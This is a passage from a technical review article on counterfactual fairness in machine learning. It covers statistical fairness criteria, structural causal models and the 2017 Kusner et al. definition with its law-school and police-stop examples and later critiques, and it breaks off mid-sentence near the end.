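# Counterfactual fairness and the problem of defining the relevant counterfactual worlds

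## Before 2017: statistical fairness tests, causal models and counterfactuals

Counterfactual fairness is a criterion for judging the predictions that statistical and machine-learning models make about people. Suppose a law school uses such a model to score its applicants. Under the definition in *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017), an applicant's score is fair if and only if the model would have given her the same score had she been of another race. To apply this definition, somebody has to decide what she would have been like in that case. She might have had the same test result and school record, or she might have grown up in another neighbourhood, gone to another school and done better or worse there. Different choices give different answers, and most of the dispute about the criterion is over how to choose.

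A is the protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which the school must not discriminate. For simplicity, it takes only the values 0 and 1. X is the observed features, the other recorded facts about the applicant, such as her test result. Y is the outcome the school wants to predict, such as whether she will do well in her first year, and Ŷ (read "Y-hat") is the predictor, the model's guess at Y. The school trains the model on past students, for whom it knows Y, but it does not know Y for the applicant.

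### Statistical tests of fairness

The simplest proposal is to keep the protected attribute A out of the model's inputs, which computer scientists call fairness through unawareness. This achieves little. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) attribute the failure to redundant encodings, which are other features from which a model can infer A. For example, the languages an applicant speaks at home may reveal her ethnic background almost as well as a ticked box on a form.

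Demographic parity looks at results instead of inputs. It requires that predictions have the same distribution in every group, which for a yes-or-no decision means

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

Demographic parity requires a school that admits 30 per cent of one group to admit 30 per cent of the other. Hardt and colleagues raised two objections. First, the school could satisfy the rule by admitting the best-qualified 30 per cent of one group and a more or less random 30 per cent of the other, which can happen without ill will if it has little training data on the second group. Second, demographic parity rules out the perfect predictor, Ŷ = Y, whenever the two groups differ in how often Y = 1. The weight of this second objection depends on Y. If first-year grades themselves reflect past discrimination, a perfect prediction of them reproduces it, and Kusner and colleagues allowed for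 this possibility when they set up their own criterion.

Hardt and colleagues preferred to compare only people with the same outcome. Their equality of opportunity requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1),

so that among the applicants who would in fact do well, the same share of each group gets in. A stricter version, equalized odds, adds the same condition for those who would do badly (Y = 0). The perfect predictor passes both.

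Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that it is generally impossible to satisfy all the attractive conditions together. They had in mind the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants. Critics had shown that its errors fell more heavily on African-American defendants, while others answered that a given score meant the same probability of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Both observations can be true. Kleinberg and colleagues called the second property calibration, which requires, for example, that about 70 per cent of the people in each group who receive a score of 0.7 turn out to have Y = 1. The critics' complaint corresponds to a failure of balance, which requires that people with Y = 1 receive the same average score in both groups, and likewise for people with Y = 0.

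Simple algebra shows why calibration and balance conflict. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members with Y = 1. Suppose that balance holds, so that people with Y = 1 have an average score of s and people with Y = 0 have an average score of t, whichever group they belong to. The group's overall average is then ps + (1 − p)t, which must equal p if the scores are calibrated. If two groups have different base rates, the same s and t must satisfy this equation for two values of p, which happens only when prediction is perfect, with s = 1 and t = 0. Calibration also makes each group's average score equal its base rate, so groups with different base rates cannot have equal average scores, as one version of demographic parity requires. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) concluded that "you can't have it all" in yes-or-no classification either.

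All of these are conditions on groups, and an applicant may reasonably want something for herself. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed that similar individuals should receive similar treatment. Formally, let M be a decision procedure that assigns to each person x a probability distribution Mx over outcomes, and let d(x, y) measure how different two people are for the task at hand. Individual fairness requires

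D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

for every pair of people, where D measures the distance between two distributions. With admission as the outcome and the usual statistical distance for D, two applicants who differ by 0.1 may have chances of admission that differ by at most ten percentage points.

Individual fairness therefore depends entirely on the metric d, which the theory does not supply. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose the metric or a civil rights organisation to propose one, and they admitted that justifying access to it was among the hardest parts of their framework. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) still described the need for a metric as the main barrier to using the idea, and suggested building one from the judgments of a fair-minded human arbiter. Counterfactual fairness has a version of the same problem. It compares an applicant with an altered version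 of herself instead of with similar applicants, but someone must still decide what the alteration leaves unchanged.

Hardt and colleagues also showed why statistical tests alone cannot settle whether a score is fair. They imagined two worlds. In one, a borrower's chance of repaying a loan varies directly with group membership, and the most accurate score adds group membership (A) to a measure of the borrower's financial activity. In the other, group membership affects income, the chance of repayment depends on income alone, and the most accurate score is just income. The first score looks like racial profiling, while the second, on its face, does not. But Hardt and colleagues chose the probabilities so that score, outcome and group membership have the same joint distribution in both worlds. Any test that uses only those three quantities, including equalized odds, must therefore give the same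 result for both scores. Adding the features to the data does not help much without assumptions about what they mean or which of them causes which.

### Similar worlds and altered equations

The applicant's question is a counterfactual, a conditional about what would have happened if something had been otherwise. Philosophers had a well-developed account of counterfactuals by the early 1970s. Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, started from a thought experiment by Frank Ramsey in which you add the "if" clause to your beliefs, adjust the others only as consistency requires, and see whether you now accept the "then" clause. Stalnaker turned this test of belief into a condition for truth by replacing the beliefs with a possible world, a complete way things could have been. The conditional is true if its "then" clause holds in the world where the "if" clause is true and which otherwise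 differs least from the actual one.

David Lewis gave a closely related account in his 1973 book on the subject. Its opening example, which Arregui (2025) quotes in *Counterfactuals*, is that if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over. For Lewis, this means that kangaroos topple over in every world where they have no tails and that otherwise resembles ours as closely as the missing tails permit. Unlike Stalnaker, who picks out a single nearest world, Lewis allows several to tie, but the difference hardly matters here. Both accounts explain why remote possibilities do not count. "If this match were struck, it would light" can be true even though a match soaked overnight would not light, because in the nearest worlds where someone strikes the match, it is as dry as it actually is.

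Neither account, in this general form, specifies which resemblances matter. Stalnaker left the choice largely to pragmatic considerations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives an example from Quine, in which Caesar is in charge during the Korean War. If the conversation is about his ruthlessness, he would have used the atom bomb; if it is about his choice of weapons, he would have used catapults. Lewis did not consider this a defect, because counterfactuals are themselves vague and an analysis should be vague in the same places, though he later offered criteria for ranking worlds. The vagueness is a problem in the applicant's case, because a world where she has another race could keep her test result the same or give her the schooling that usually goes with that race, and each version resembles ours in a different way.

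The computer scientist Judea Pearl took a different approach, based on equations. A structural causal model consists of background variables U that no observed variable causes, a probability distribution over U, and one equation for each observed variable, giving its value as a function of its causes. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect gives a graph, and a variable's descendants are the variables that can be reached from it by following the arrows. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing its equation with that value. Pearl writes the intervention that sets A to 0 as do(A = 0) or A←0. The other equations stay the same, so the change passes only to the descendants of A.

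A small invented example shows how this yields an answer about one person. Let A = 1 for applicants from a group whose schools prepare pupils better for the admission test, an advantage worth two points, and let U collect everything else that goes into the result. The model's score is ten times the test result:

X = 2A + U  
Ŷ = 10X

The applicant has A = 1 and X = 5, so her score is 50. Pearl's procedure for finding what her score would have been with A = 0 has three steps.

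1. *Abduction.* Infer the background variables from what is known about her. Since 5 = 2 × 1 + U, her U is 3.
2. *Action.* Replace whatever determined A by A = 0, and keep the two equations above.
3. *Prediction.* Recompute with her own U. Her test result becomes 2 × 0 + 3 = 3 and her score becomes 30.

So the model would have scored her differently. It still passes the unawareness test, because A does not appear in the scoring rule.

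The evidence may not determine U exactly. Suppose the school had recorded only whether she passed, with a pass mark of 4, and that U is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 5. Her pass with A = 1 shows her U is 2, 3, 4 or 5. With A = 0 she would have passed in two of those four cases, so the answer to her question is now a probability of one half, which depends on the assumed distribution of U. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) treats the three steps as the definition of a counterfactual within a structural causal model, and warns that the answers depend strongly on the details of the model, including its treatment of the background variables.

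Pearl's account can be read as fixing in advance which resemblances between worlds matter, a question Stalnaker and Lewis left open. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) explains that the altered world shares its background conditions with the actual one but differs in its causal laws, and Pearl spoke of a "minimal change of mechanisms". This gives definite answers, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a dispute over whether anyone can interpret the structural equations without already relying on counterfactuals. In the example, whoever writes X = 2A + U has already asserted that this applicant, with everything in U unchanged, would have scored two points lower on the test in the other group. The three steps derive consequences from that assertion without supporting it.

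### Average effects and effects on one person

Evidence for such an assertion is hard to come by, for a reason that Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. The effect of a treatment t on a single unit u, compared with an alternative c, is the difference Yₜ(u) − Y꜀(u) between the results that u would show under each. Nobody can observe both. A fourth-grader who spends the year on a new arithmetic programme does not also spend it on the standard one. Statisticians therefore usually settle for the average causal effect, E(Yₜ) − E(Y꜀), which they can estimate by giving t to some pupils and c to others. (Holland did not think that race could be a treatment at all, a view that later critics of counterfactual fairness took up.)

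The average effect of a treatment can hide very different effects on individuals. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) describes two groups of patients in which 40 per cent would survive without a treatment and 60 per cent with it. In the first group, the treatment saves 20 per cent and harms nobody. In the second, it saves 50 per cent and kills 30 per cent. The average effect is the same in both groups, and even a perfectly run experiment could not distinguish them, because it would reveal only the two survival rates.

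The same thing can happen with a protected attribute. A school might check that the admission rate would be equal if everyone belonged to one group or everyone to the other:

P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = 0)) = P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = 1)).

Kusner and colleagues objected that a model can satisfy this criterion while discriminating strongly against half of the individuals and strongly in favour of the other half. They did not think society should be content with such a guarantee.

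The two kinds of effect can also differ in the opposite direction. This happens if the equation is still X = 2A + U but the school scores applicants by 10U, which it can compute from the record as 10(X − 2A). Changing the applicant's group now leaves her score at 30, because her U stays the same. A real applicant with A = 0 and the same test result of 5, however, has a U of 5 and a score of 50. Comparing people with equal test results therefore shows a gap of twenty points between the groups, although no individual's score would have changed with her group. Kusner and colleagues worked through a case of this form to show that their criterion concerns differences within one person, not between two people with equal test results but different backgrounds.

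Wu and Wang place counterfactual fairness in the most demanding class of causal questions, those about individual outcomes. Randomization is enough to answer many questions about averages, but to apply Pearl's three steps to one person, an analyst needs a structural causal model of how the data arose and a way to recover that person's background variables from the recorded data.

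## 2017: the definition of counterfactual fairness and how to build a predictor that meets it

Kusner and colleagues turned the applicant's question into a condition on the school's predictor. Their definition presupposes a structural causal model of how race, test results and the other variables come about. Relative to that model, a predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x in group a,

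P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other group a′ that the person could have belonged to.

### What the two sides of the equation compare

Ŷ_{A←a}(U) is the prediction that a person with background variables U would receive if an intervention set her group to a. On the left, a is the group she already belongs to, so the intervention changes nothing and this is her actual prediction. On the right, the intervention moves her to group a′. The evidence after the vertical bar is the same on both sides because both concern the same person. The analyst uses her actual record to infer what her U is likely to be, and that U stays the same when her group is changed.

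Both sides are probability distributions because the record may leave U uncertain. When the record determines U, as it does for the applicant with A = 1 and a test result of 5, each side puts all its probability on one score. The predictor 10X fails because its score is 50 on the left and 30 on the right, while 10(X − 2A) passes because its score is 30 on both sides.

Only U stays the same when A changes, so the definition differs from the common paraphrase that someone of another group must get the same prediction "with all other attributes equal". The applicant's test result is a descendant of A, so it falls from 5 to 3 in the other world. Changing A in her file but leaving the 5 in place would reverse the definition's verdicts. The predictor 10X would pass, since A does not appear in it, while 10(X − 2A) would fail because it jumps from 30 to 50. In *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*,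 a review by the same four researchers, Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) spelled out that the "other things" that stay equal are the background variables.

The equation compares distributions, so it allows for chance. A school that admitted people by coin toss would satisfy it, even if the coin might have landed differently in the other world. Kusner and colleagues considered a stricter version, in which the two predictions must be equal with probability one, but they doubted that such independent noise is unfair. The two versions agree when the school computes its score from the record without any randomness. The coin example also shows that the definition does not require accuracy, a point Silva (2024) makes in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. Silva, one of the four original authors, describes the criterion as a filter on the information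 a predictor may use, within which the school is free to predict as well as it can.

### Which inputs are safe

The easiest way to satisfy the definition follows from what Kusner and colleagues call Lemma 1: a predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function of variables that are not descendants of A. (A itself does not count as such a variable.)

To prove this, let W be a variable that A does not affect, directly or through others. The evidence is the same on both sides of the equation, so abduction gives the same distribution over U. Neither the equation for W nor the equations for its causes contain A, since otherwise there would be a path of arrows from A to W. Setting A to another value therefore changes none of these equations. For each value of U, W is the same in both worlds, and so is anything the school computes from W and other variables that A does not affect. Background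 variables have no observed causes, so A does not affect them either, and any function of U alone is fair.

Lemma 1 gives a sufficient condition for counterfactual fairness, but not a necessary one. The score 10(X − 2A) violates the condition by using both A and its descendant X, but it is still counterfactually fair because the two effects of A cancel, leaving 10U. Kusner and colleagues expected such cancellations to be rare unless someone designs them. They also noted that one may want to use some descendants of A if the path by which A affects them seems acceptable.

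Under the lemma, a predictor can use some variables that many people would want to exclude. Suppose that race is protected and that the causal model has an arrow from a mother's race to her child's. The mother's race is not a descendant of the child's, so a school could use it to score applicants and still satisfy the definition. Kusner and colleagues replied that the problem would be the list of protected attributes, and that one should typically expect this list to include the causes of everything on it.

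Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, read this advice as a requirement and doubted that anyone could meet it for race. In the United States, a child's race is correlated with the family's education, wealth and neighbourhood. Adding the parents' race to the protected list does not solve the problem, because the parents' race is correlated with the same circumstances one generation earlier. At some point the analyst has to stop going back and decide which of these circumstances would have been different for the applicant.

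Silva answers that the advice was never a requirement. The paragraph came out of a discussion with reviewers at an earlier conference, and Silva takes the blame for its confusing wording. Silva treats the protected list as a value judgement that people make before applying the definition and may revise after looking at the causal model. This settles what the definition requires, but whoever draws up the list must still decide whether to include the applicant's family history.

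### Red cars and high-crime regions

Kusner and colleagues' best-known example shows how leaving race out of a predictor can create unfairness. An insurer wants to predict drivers' accident rates, Y. Aggressive drivers (high U) have more accidents and also tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group are more likely to drive red cars too, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. In a linear version, with X as a measure of how red a driver's car is,

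X = αA + βU  
Y = γU.

Take α = β = 1 and γ = 2. Let half the drivers have A = 1 and half A = 0, and let U have mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups. Y is then the difference from the average accident rate. A driver with A = 1 and U = 0.5 has X = 1.5 and Y = 1. With A = 0, her X would have been 0.5 and her Y would still have been 1.

Suppose first that the insurer ignores race and fits a straight line that predicts Y from X. The slope of the best line is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. The covariance is 2, which is βγ times the variance of U. The variance of X is 1.25, with 0.25 from A and 1 from U. The slope is 2/1.25 = 1.6. Since the average X is 0.5 and the average Y is 0, the line is Ŷ = 1.6X − 0.8.

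If the insurer uses both X and A, it can work out U exactly, because U = X − A. The best predictor is then Ŷ = 2X − 2A, which equals 2U.

| Predictor | Actual world (A = 1, X = 1.5) | Other world (A = 0, X = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| X alone: 1.6X − 0.8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| X and A: 2X − 2A | 1 | 1 |

The predictor that ignores race predicts a higher risk for this driver because of her group's taste in cars. Its average prediction is 0.8 for drivers with A = 1 and −0.8 for drivers with A = 0, although the two groups have the same accident rate. The predictor that uses race predicts her risk correctly in both worlds. A red car is evidence of aggression, but the insurer can only tell how strong that evidence is if it knows how much of the car's redness is associated with race.

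Using race is not always enough. In Kusner and colleagues' second example, a city predicts arrests in order to decide where to send police. X is now the neighbourhood where a resident lives, which depends on race because of segregated housing. Neighbourhoods with more police also have more arrests, so X affects Y directly:

X = αA + βU  
Y = γU + θX.

A regression on X and A can again recover U, as (X − αA)/β, and can therefore predict Y perfectly. Substituting the first equation into the second shows what it predicts for a resident in group a:

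Ŷ = γU + θ(αa + βU) = (γ + θβ)U + αθa.

The last term depends on the resident's group, so the predictor is not counterfactually fair. With the same numbers as before and θ = 1, a resident with A = 1 and U = 0.5 gets a prediction of 2.5, which would have been 1.5 with A = 0. (The paper's supplement prints a different coefficient on U, γ − α²θv_A/(βv_U), where v_A and v_U are the variances of A and U. It does not follow from these equations. It results from reusing the covariance of X and Y from the red-car example, where X had no effect on Y. The term αθa is correct, so the paper's conclusion stands.)

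The city can get a fair predictor by regressing Y on U alone. Here that gives Ŷ = 3U + 0.5, which predicts 2 for this resident in both worlds. But U stands for socioeconomic factors and policing practices together, and Y is still arrests. The fair predictor removes the part of the arrest rate that is due to race under the causal model. Any excessive policing that the analyst included in U remains in the prediction.

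### Correcting for historical bias

In the second example, the recorded outcome Y is itself the product of unequal treatment. Kusner and colleagues claimed that their criterion handles this because it restricts the prediction Ŷ without taking Y as the standard of fairness. They illustrated this with a bank that wants to know whether clients will default on a loan. Some employers are prejudiced against one group, and people without jobs default more often, so group membership affects default through employment.

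A perfect predictor, Ŷ = Y, satisfies equalized odds but is not counterfactually fair, because some clients who default would have had a job and repaid the loan had they belonged to another group. To be counterfactually fair, the bank should predict from background variables, such as the client's qualifications, and choose the function of them that comes closest to Y. Kusner and colleagues described this as projecting Y into the space of fair decisions, which removes historical bias as a by-product. They also thought this approach made the conflicts between statistical criteria irrelevant, since there is little reason to match error rates or calibration to a biased outcome.

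The claim needs qualifying because the method removes only the bias that the causal model represents as an effect of A, as the policing example shows, and because the discrimination that produced Y may continue after the prediction. In the reviews published by NIPS (2017), which accepted the paper, one reviewer described a woman whose business fails because customers avoid it, even if the bank treats her fairly. Kusner and colleagues conceded in their supplement that fair predictions cannot directly change this, but believed that isolated fair decisions help in the long run.

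A student admitted on a counterfactually fair score may still face worse odds of graduating, and may lose time and money as a result. Silva later called this criticism better motivated than the technical ones. Silva answers that institutions should carry more of the risk, for example through public funds that cover part of the loss on a loan, or easier transfers between university programmes. A school or bank would have to adopt such policies in addition to counterfactual fairness.

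### The FairLearning algorithm

A school has to estimate the background variables before it can use them. Kusner and colleagues' procedure, FairLearning, takes a causal model and data on past students as input.

1. For each past student, use the causal model to work out which values of U are compatible with her record (x, a) and how probable each one is. Draw a number of values at random from this distribution.
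2. Replace the student in the data by several copies, one for each value drawn.
3. Fit a predictor of Y to the enlarged data, with U and any features that do not descend from A as its only inputs.
4. For a new applicant, work out the distribution of U from her record, and report the average of the predictions over that distribution.

Steps 1 and 4 are the abduction step of Pearl's method, and only they use race and test results, as evidence about U. The school does not know the outcome Y when a student applies, so it does not use Y to estimate her U. One NIPS reviewer asked whether this procedure was necessary, since for the law-school data one could subtract the effects of race and sex from each grade and take the main factor common to what is left. The reviewer also found it hard to say what the algorithm guarantees and under which assumptions.

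The assumptions come in three strengths, which the paper calls levels. At Level 1, the school uses only recorded features that are not descendants of A. It needs no equations, but it does need to know which features those are, as *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* (2023) points out, and when A is race or sex there may be none. At Level 2, the analyst postulates hidden variables that influence the recorded ones with some randomness, such as a student's knowledge. At Level 3, the equations are fully deterministic. A common form is the additive one,

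X = f(A) + e,

where e is an error term that stands for everything else. The school can compute e exactly, by subtracting f(A) from X, and can use it as an input.

Kusner and colleagues acknowledged that data cannot confirm such equations, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations and even experiments on every variable would not identify the right set. They recommended treating whatever remains untested as a provisional conjecture, and mentioned that a school could try to be approximately fair under several causal models at once. There is a further risk when software infers hidden variables from the data with little guidance from theory. *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* (2023) warns that the data may fail to determine such a variable, so its estimate can be correlated with the protected attribute it is supposed to be free of.

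### Whether an averaged prediction is still fair

Step 4 also has a problem, even if the causal model is right. The school reports a single number computed from the applicant's record. In the other world she might have had a different record, and the school would then have averaged over a different distribution of U.

For example, suppose the predictor in the pass-or-fail version of the admission test is 10U, which is fair by Lemma 1. The pass mark is 4 and U runs from 0 to 5. If an applicant with A = 1 passed, the school knows only that her U is 2, 3, 4 or 5, so it reports the average of 10U over those values, 35. If she had belonged to the other group, she would still have passed with a U of 4 or 5, and the school would have reported 45. With a U of 2 or 3, she would have failed. The school would then have known only that her U was 0, 1, 2 or 3, and would have reported 15.

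So her score would have been 45 or 15, with equal probability, and never her actual score of 35. Even the average of the two, 30, differs from it. The reported score violates the definition, although the causal model is correct and 10U satisfies the definition.

Loftus and colleagues state that a predictor is guaranteed to be counterfactually fair if it averages a function of U over the distribution of U given the person's record. This is true if the prediction in the other world uses the applicant's record from the actual world, since the average is then 35 in both worlds. But a school in the other world would have only her record from that world. The 2017 supplement acknowledges that averaged predictions depend on A when the record does not determine U, and explains this as a comparison across individuals, not within one. In the example, however, 35 and 15 are scores of the same applicant.

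The problem disappears when the record determines U, as it does in an additive Level 3 model. In a Level 2 model, the size of the problem depends on how the random part of each grade carries over from one world to the other, and the model does not have to specify this.

### The law-school study

Kusner and colleagues tried their method on data from a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 law schools in the United States. They predicted each student's average first-year grade from college grades (GPA), the score on the law-school entrance examination (LSAT), and two protected attributes, race and sex. They trained their predictors on 80 per cent of the students and tested them on the rest.

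Because they believed that race and sex affect both GPA and LSAT scores, they had no inputs to use at Level 1. For Level 2 they postulated a hidden variable, knowledge (K), which is independent of race and sex. In this model, K, race and sex determine the expected values of a student's GPA, LSAT score and first-year grade, and the actual values vary randomly around them. A predictor that uses only the estimated K is called Fair K.

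For Level 3 they used additive equations, such as

GPA = constant + effect of race + effect of sex + e.

They estimated e for each student by subtracting the GPA predicted by race and sex alone from the actual GPA, did the same for the LSAT, and predicted first-year grades from the two remainders. This predictor, called Fair Add, assumes that a student's GPA would be the same distance from the expected GPA in any group. For example, if a Black woman's GPA is 0.2 above what the equation predicts for Black women, then as a white woman she would have had a GPA 0.2 above what it predicts for white women.

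The accuracy measure was root mean squared error, roughly the typical size of a mistake. The grades are standardized, so an error of 1 is about one standard deviation.

| Predictor | Inputs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair K | estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair Add | GPA and LSAT minus the effects of race and sex | 0.918 |

Kusner and colleagues concluded that fairness slightly reduces accuracy. Their table omits a natural point of comparison, the error from always predicting the same grade. *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* reports it in a rerun on 20,412 white, Black and Asian students, with race as the only protected attribute. The error was 0.952 for this constant predictor, 0.896 for the full predictor, which uses GPA, LSAT and race, and 0.932 for the 2017 fair predictor with a hidden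 variable. The full predictor therefore accounts for about 11 per cent of the variance in first-year grades, and the fair predictor for about 4 per cent. The loss of accuracy is large relative to what can be predicted from these data, and it looks small in the original table mainly because no predictor does well on them.

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) reran the experiment with only Black and white students and also found that Fair K gives up accuracy for fairness. Fair K's error was 1.086, while a rival method had an error of 1.052 but reduced unfairness less.

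### What the fairness test could show

Kusner and colleagues also tested whether the two ordinary predictors, Full and Unaware, are counterfactually fair. They assumed that the Level 2 model is true, fitted it to the survey, and used it to generate artificial students, once with their recorded race and sex and once with race or sex switched. A fair predictor's predictions would have the same distribution for both sets. For Full, the distributions differed when the researchers switched race between white and Black, Asian or Mexican, but hardly at all when they switched sex. Unaware showed the same pattern with smaller differences. Sex made little difference because it had almost no effect on GPA or LSAT in the fitted model.

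These results show that Full and Unaware would be unfair if knowledge, race and sex produced grades in the way the causal model describes. They are not evidence that grades do come about that way, and under another causal model the same predictors could be judged differently. Kusner and colleagues anticipated the complaint that their method was bound to do well on a model that obeys their own assumptions. They replied that machine learning researchers normally assess causal methods by simulation, with the true model among those the method can represent, and that they wanted to see how the method behaves with limited data. That is a reasonable defence of the study as a demonstration of the algorithm, but a school that wanted to know whether its own scores are fair would need separate reasons to believe the causal model.

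*Contrastive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019) alludes to a second limitation when it calls the evaluation "population level" and possibly inadequate. The test compares distributions of predictions over all students, and these can match even if many students do better in one world and equally many do worse. Kusner and colleagues themselves raised this objection to average effects. A difference between the distributions is therefore a sign of unfairness under the assumed model, but a match would not have established fairness to each student.

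One NIPS reviewer had asked for experiments in which the assumptions are false. *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* reports some experiments of this kind, using artificial data for which the true equations were known. With the correct causal model, the 2017 method's predictions differed between worlds by 3.07 on average, on a standard measure of the distance between distributions. With an incorrect model, the distance rose to 3.79. The prediction error fell slightly, from 1.34 to 1.30, so an analyst who chose between the causal models by predictive accuracy would have chosen the incorrect one.

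The details of the law-school model are open to dispute. *FairPFN* (2025) adds two arrows to it, from GPA to LSAT and from LSAT to first-year grades, because their order in time makes such effects plausible.

### Who gets into the data

Fawkes and colleagues raised a more serious difficulty, which arises because the survey covers only people who went to law school. The study's causal models assume that the hidden variables are independent of race and sex among these students. This implies that if the men in the data had been born women, they would, as a group, have had the same grades as the women in the data, and all of them would still have gone to college and taken the LSAT. In the 1950s, when few women had access to higher education, the second implication would clearly have been false of most male students. Fawkes and colleagues see no reason to assume that it is true today.

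This kind of selection can make hidden variables depend on sex even if the two are unrelated at birth. Suppose that talent is equally common among girls and boys, but that women need more of it to get as far as applying. The women in the data are then more talented on average than the men. A model that assumes equal talent in both groups will wrongly treat this difference as an effect of sex on grades and remove it.

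Fawkes and colleagues argue that the result can be unfair. In their example, applicants with a severe disability can study only half as long each day as other people. Those who still finish college and do well on the LSAT are probably exceptional, and would have been outstanding without the disability. But under the usual models, the counterfactual version of an average applicant with the disability is an average applicant without it. The correction for past disadvantage, one of the criterion's attractions, would therefore be too small.

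Silva replies with an example of two applicants who have the same score, only one of whom has the disability. If nobody's score would be lower without the disability than with it, the disabled applicant would score at least as high without it, and the other applicant would score no higher with it. A predictor that adds up both scores for each person, with positive weights, must then rank the disabled applicant at least as high as the other. The example shows that the criterion can give credit in the right direction, but not that the credit is large enough, which is what Fawkes and colleagues disputed. Whether it is large enough depends on how many people the disability kept from applying at all.

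### Police stops in New York

The supplement contains a second illustration, which uses the New York Police Department's 38,609 records of street stops of men in 2014. In Kusner and colleagues' causal model, race and a single hidden factor influence whether officers frisked or searched a man, used force or arrested him. They called the factor "Criminality" and meant it to cover other aspects of the man that the police took into account and that are independent of race. They wrote that they "do not claim that this model has a solid theoretical basis".

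Officers arrested 12.1 per cent of the 4,492 white men they had stopped and 19.8 per cent of the 2,414 Black Hispanic men, the highest rate for any group. Using the model, the researchers estimated that there would have been 3,722 arrests if every man stopped had been white and 6,439 if every man had been Black Hispanic. The actual number was 5,659.

These numbers warrant caution even as an illustration. If the hidden factor is independent of race, a population of only white men should have been arrested at about the rate for white men, which would give roughly 4,700 arrests, not 3,722. The gap suggests that the fitted model reproduces the records only loosely.

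The independence assumption is also hard to defend for men whom the police chose to stop. Loftus and colleagues explained why a year later, using drug possession as an example. Suppose race has nothing to do with carrying drugs, but officers stop members of one group on slight suspicion and everyone else only on strong suspicion. The others who are stopped will then carry drugs more often, so race and drug possession will be related in the police records although they are unrelated in the city. The records may look the same as they would if race affected drug possession and the police stopped people without regard to race. The two causal models give opposite answers about what a man would have been carrying had he been of another race, and the recorded stops alone cannot show which model is right.

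## Since 2017: when several causal models fit the same data

Searching people at random could help decide between the two accounts of drug possession. Other causal models give the same predictions for every possible observation and experiment, but different answers about what a particular person would have been like in another group.

### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

Let X = 1 if an applicant passes a test and X = 0 if she fails. Let U be the toss of a fair coin, 0 or 1, which has nothing to do with her group A. Consider two causal models:

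Model 1: X = U  
Model 2: X = U if A = 0, and X = 1 − U if A = 1.

In both models, half of each group passes, and half would still pass if a researcher could assign people to groups at random. An experiment that set the test results would not change group membership. The two models therefore predict the same observations and the same experimental results.

The two models give opposite counterfactual outcomes for every individual. For example, an applicant with A = 0 who passed has U = 1. If she had A = 1 instead, she would still have passed under model 1 but failed under model 2. If the school admits everyone who passes, so that Ŷ = X, its decisions are counterfactually fair to everyone under model 1, but under model 2 each applicant would have received the opposite decision had their A been different.

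Only a constant predictor is fair in both. To prove this, let f(x, a) be the probability that the school admits an applicant with test result x in group a. Changing A leaves x as it is in model 1 and flips it in model 2, so fairness requires

In Model 1, f(0, 0) = f(0, 1) and f(1, 0) = f(1, 1). In Model 2, f(0, 0) = f(1, 1) and f(1, 0) = f(0, 1).

Together these give f(0, 0) = f(0, 1) = f(1, 0) = f(1, 1), so the school must admit everyone with the same probability, whatever the test result.

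Many other models fit the same data, because the share of people whose result would change in the other group could be anything from zero to 100 per cent. Data can narrow this range when the pass rate is far from one half. If 90 per cent of each group passes, at most 20 per cent of people could have had a different result in the other group, because each of them would fail in one of the two worlds and only 10 per cent fail in each.

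### Approximate fairness under several models

Russell, Kusner and two colleagues, who had proposed the original definition, took up this problem in a companion paper, *When Worlds Collide* (2017). They describe a university that wants to predict which students will graduate on time, so that it can admit them to an honours programme. The university believes that race affects whether a student needs a job, and that a job leaves less time for study.

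People might disagree about this model's arrows, for example about whether race also affects study directly. They might disagree about its hidden variables, such as how much of a student's record reflects motivation and how much is noise. Or they might disagree about which effects of race should count, since a strict meritocrat may want to hold hours of study fixed. This last dispute is about values, and no amount of data could resolve it.

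Russell and colleagues argued that exact fairness under many models leaves almost nothing to predict with. Each model that assigns people different counterfactual versions adds new equations for the predictor to satisfy, and in the limit only constant predictors satisfy them all. Two random models may be enough to force a constant predictor if one of them allows a person's record in the other world to take any value, as normally distributed noise does. However, if some feature is a non-descendant of A in every model, a predictor that uses only this feature is fair in all of them by Lemma 1.

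Their solution was to relax the definition. A predictor f satisfies (ε, δ)-approximate counterfactual fairness if, for every person and every other group a′,

P(|f(X_{A←a}, a) − f(X_{A←a′}, a′)| ≤ ε | X = x, A = a) ≥ 1 − δ.

X_{A←a′} is the record that the person would have had in group a′. For scores out of 100, with ε = 5 and δ = 0.1, each applicant's score must have at least a 90 per cent chance of staying within five points when her group changes. In a deterministic model, an applicant's record determines the record she would have had in the other group, so δ is 0 and only ε matters. Because the condition compares the scores that the school would report for her two records, it also detects the unfairness that can arise when a school averages over uncertain background variables.

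To find such a predictor, they minimise

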